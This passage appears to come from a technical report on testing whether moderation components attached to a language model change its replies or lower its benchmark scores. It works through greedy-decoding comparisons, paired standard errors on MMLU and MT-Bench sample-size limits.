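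Comparing complete replies under greedy decoding is a useful second test because it includes the cache and the token-by-token generation that users depend on. But rounding alone can make replies differ. If it changes the most likely token at one position in 10,000, about 9.5% of 1,000-token replies will contain at least one change, and the text after that change may differ too. The share of replies that differ between runs A and M therefore also needs to be compared with the share that differ between runs A and B.

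Sharing a random number sequence can also break the separation. If a moderation component draws from the same sequence as the generator, the generator gets different draws and writes different text even though its probabilities are unchanged. Each path should therefore have its own sequence.

The test also needs enough prompts. Wei and colleagues' comparison for ADTGuard covered only two. Even if monitoring changed 77% of replies, both replies would still be unchanged about 5% of the time. As with false alarms, it takes about 3,000 replies, all unchanged, to bring the upper confidence limit on the share of changed replies down to 0.1%.

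Some of the conversations should continue for several turns after a moderation check, because a verdict left in the cache affects only later text. The operator should also deliberately leave an adapter on once, to confirm that the test can detect a fault.

### How precisely a benchmark can measure a loss

When moderation is meant to change some replies, the operator cannot use equality tests to tell whether the assistant has become worse, and needs a benchmark instead. Both systems should answer the same questions, and the operator should compare their results question by question.

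Let $b$ be the share of questions that change from wrong to right when moderation is on, and $c$ the share that change from right to wrong. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, so the score changes by $b-c$. The average squared contribution is $b+c$. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance, and for $n$ questions the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

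Suppose 5% of 14,000 answers change between right and wrong, half in each direction. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is $\sqrt{0.05/14{,}000}$, or about 0.19 percentage points. If the two systems had answered separate sets of 14,000 questions and each got about half right, it would be about 0.60 points. Pairing makes the comparison three times as precise because both systems answer the same questions, so neither can get an easier set by chance.

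This precision makes small losses on MMLU meaningful. Zephyr lost 1.05 points when Krishna and colleagues added the gated duplicated layers. They do not report how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but even if a fifth of all answers had changed, the standard error would be only 0.38 points, and the drop would be nearly three times that.

A real loss can be too small to show up as statistically significant, so the operator should decide in advance what loss would be acceptable and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a standard error of 0.19 points and no observed difference, the 95% interval is about ±0.37 points, which would rule out a loss of half a point but not a quarter of a point.

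MT-Bench is far less precise because it has only 80 questions. Krishna and colleagues averaged three runs of the judge model and based their error bars on the differences between those runs. Averaging reduces the noise in the judge's ratings but not the error from testing only 80 questions.

Let $\sigma_q$ be the standard deviation, across questions, of the true difference between two systems' replies, and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of the judge's noise in that difference. With $R$ runs of the judge, the standard error of the average difference is

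$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{80}+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{80R}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_q$ is 1.5 points and $\sigma_j$ is 1 point. One run gives a standard error of 0.20 and three runs give 0.18. Even unlimited runs would not bring it below 0.17. Error bars based only on the variation between three runs would give a standard error of about 0.06, a third of the actual 0.18.

MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so it can also miss a gate's mistakes altogether. A gate that blocks 1% of harmless conversations has a 45% chance of blocking none of the 80.
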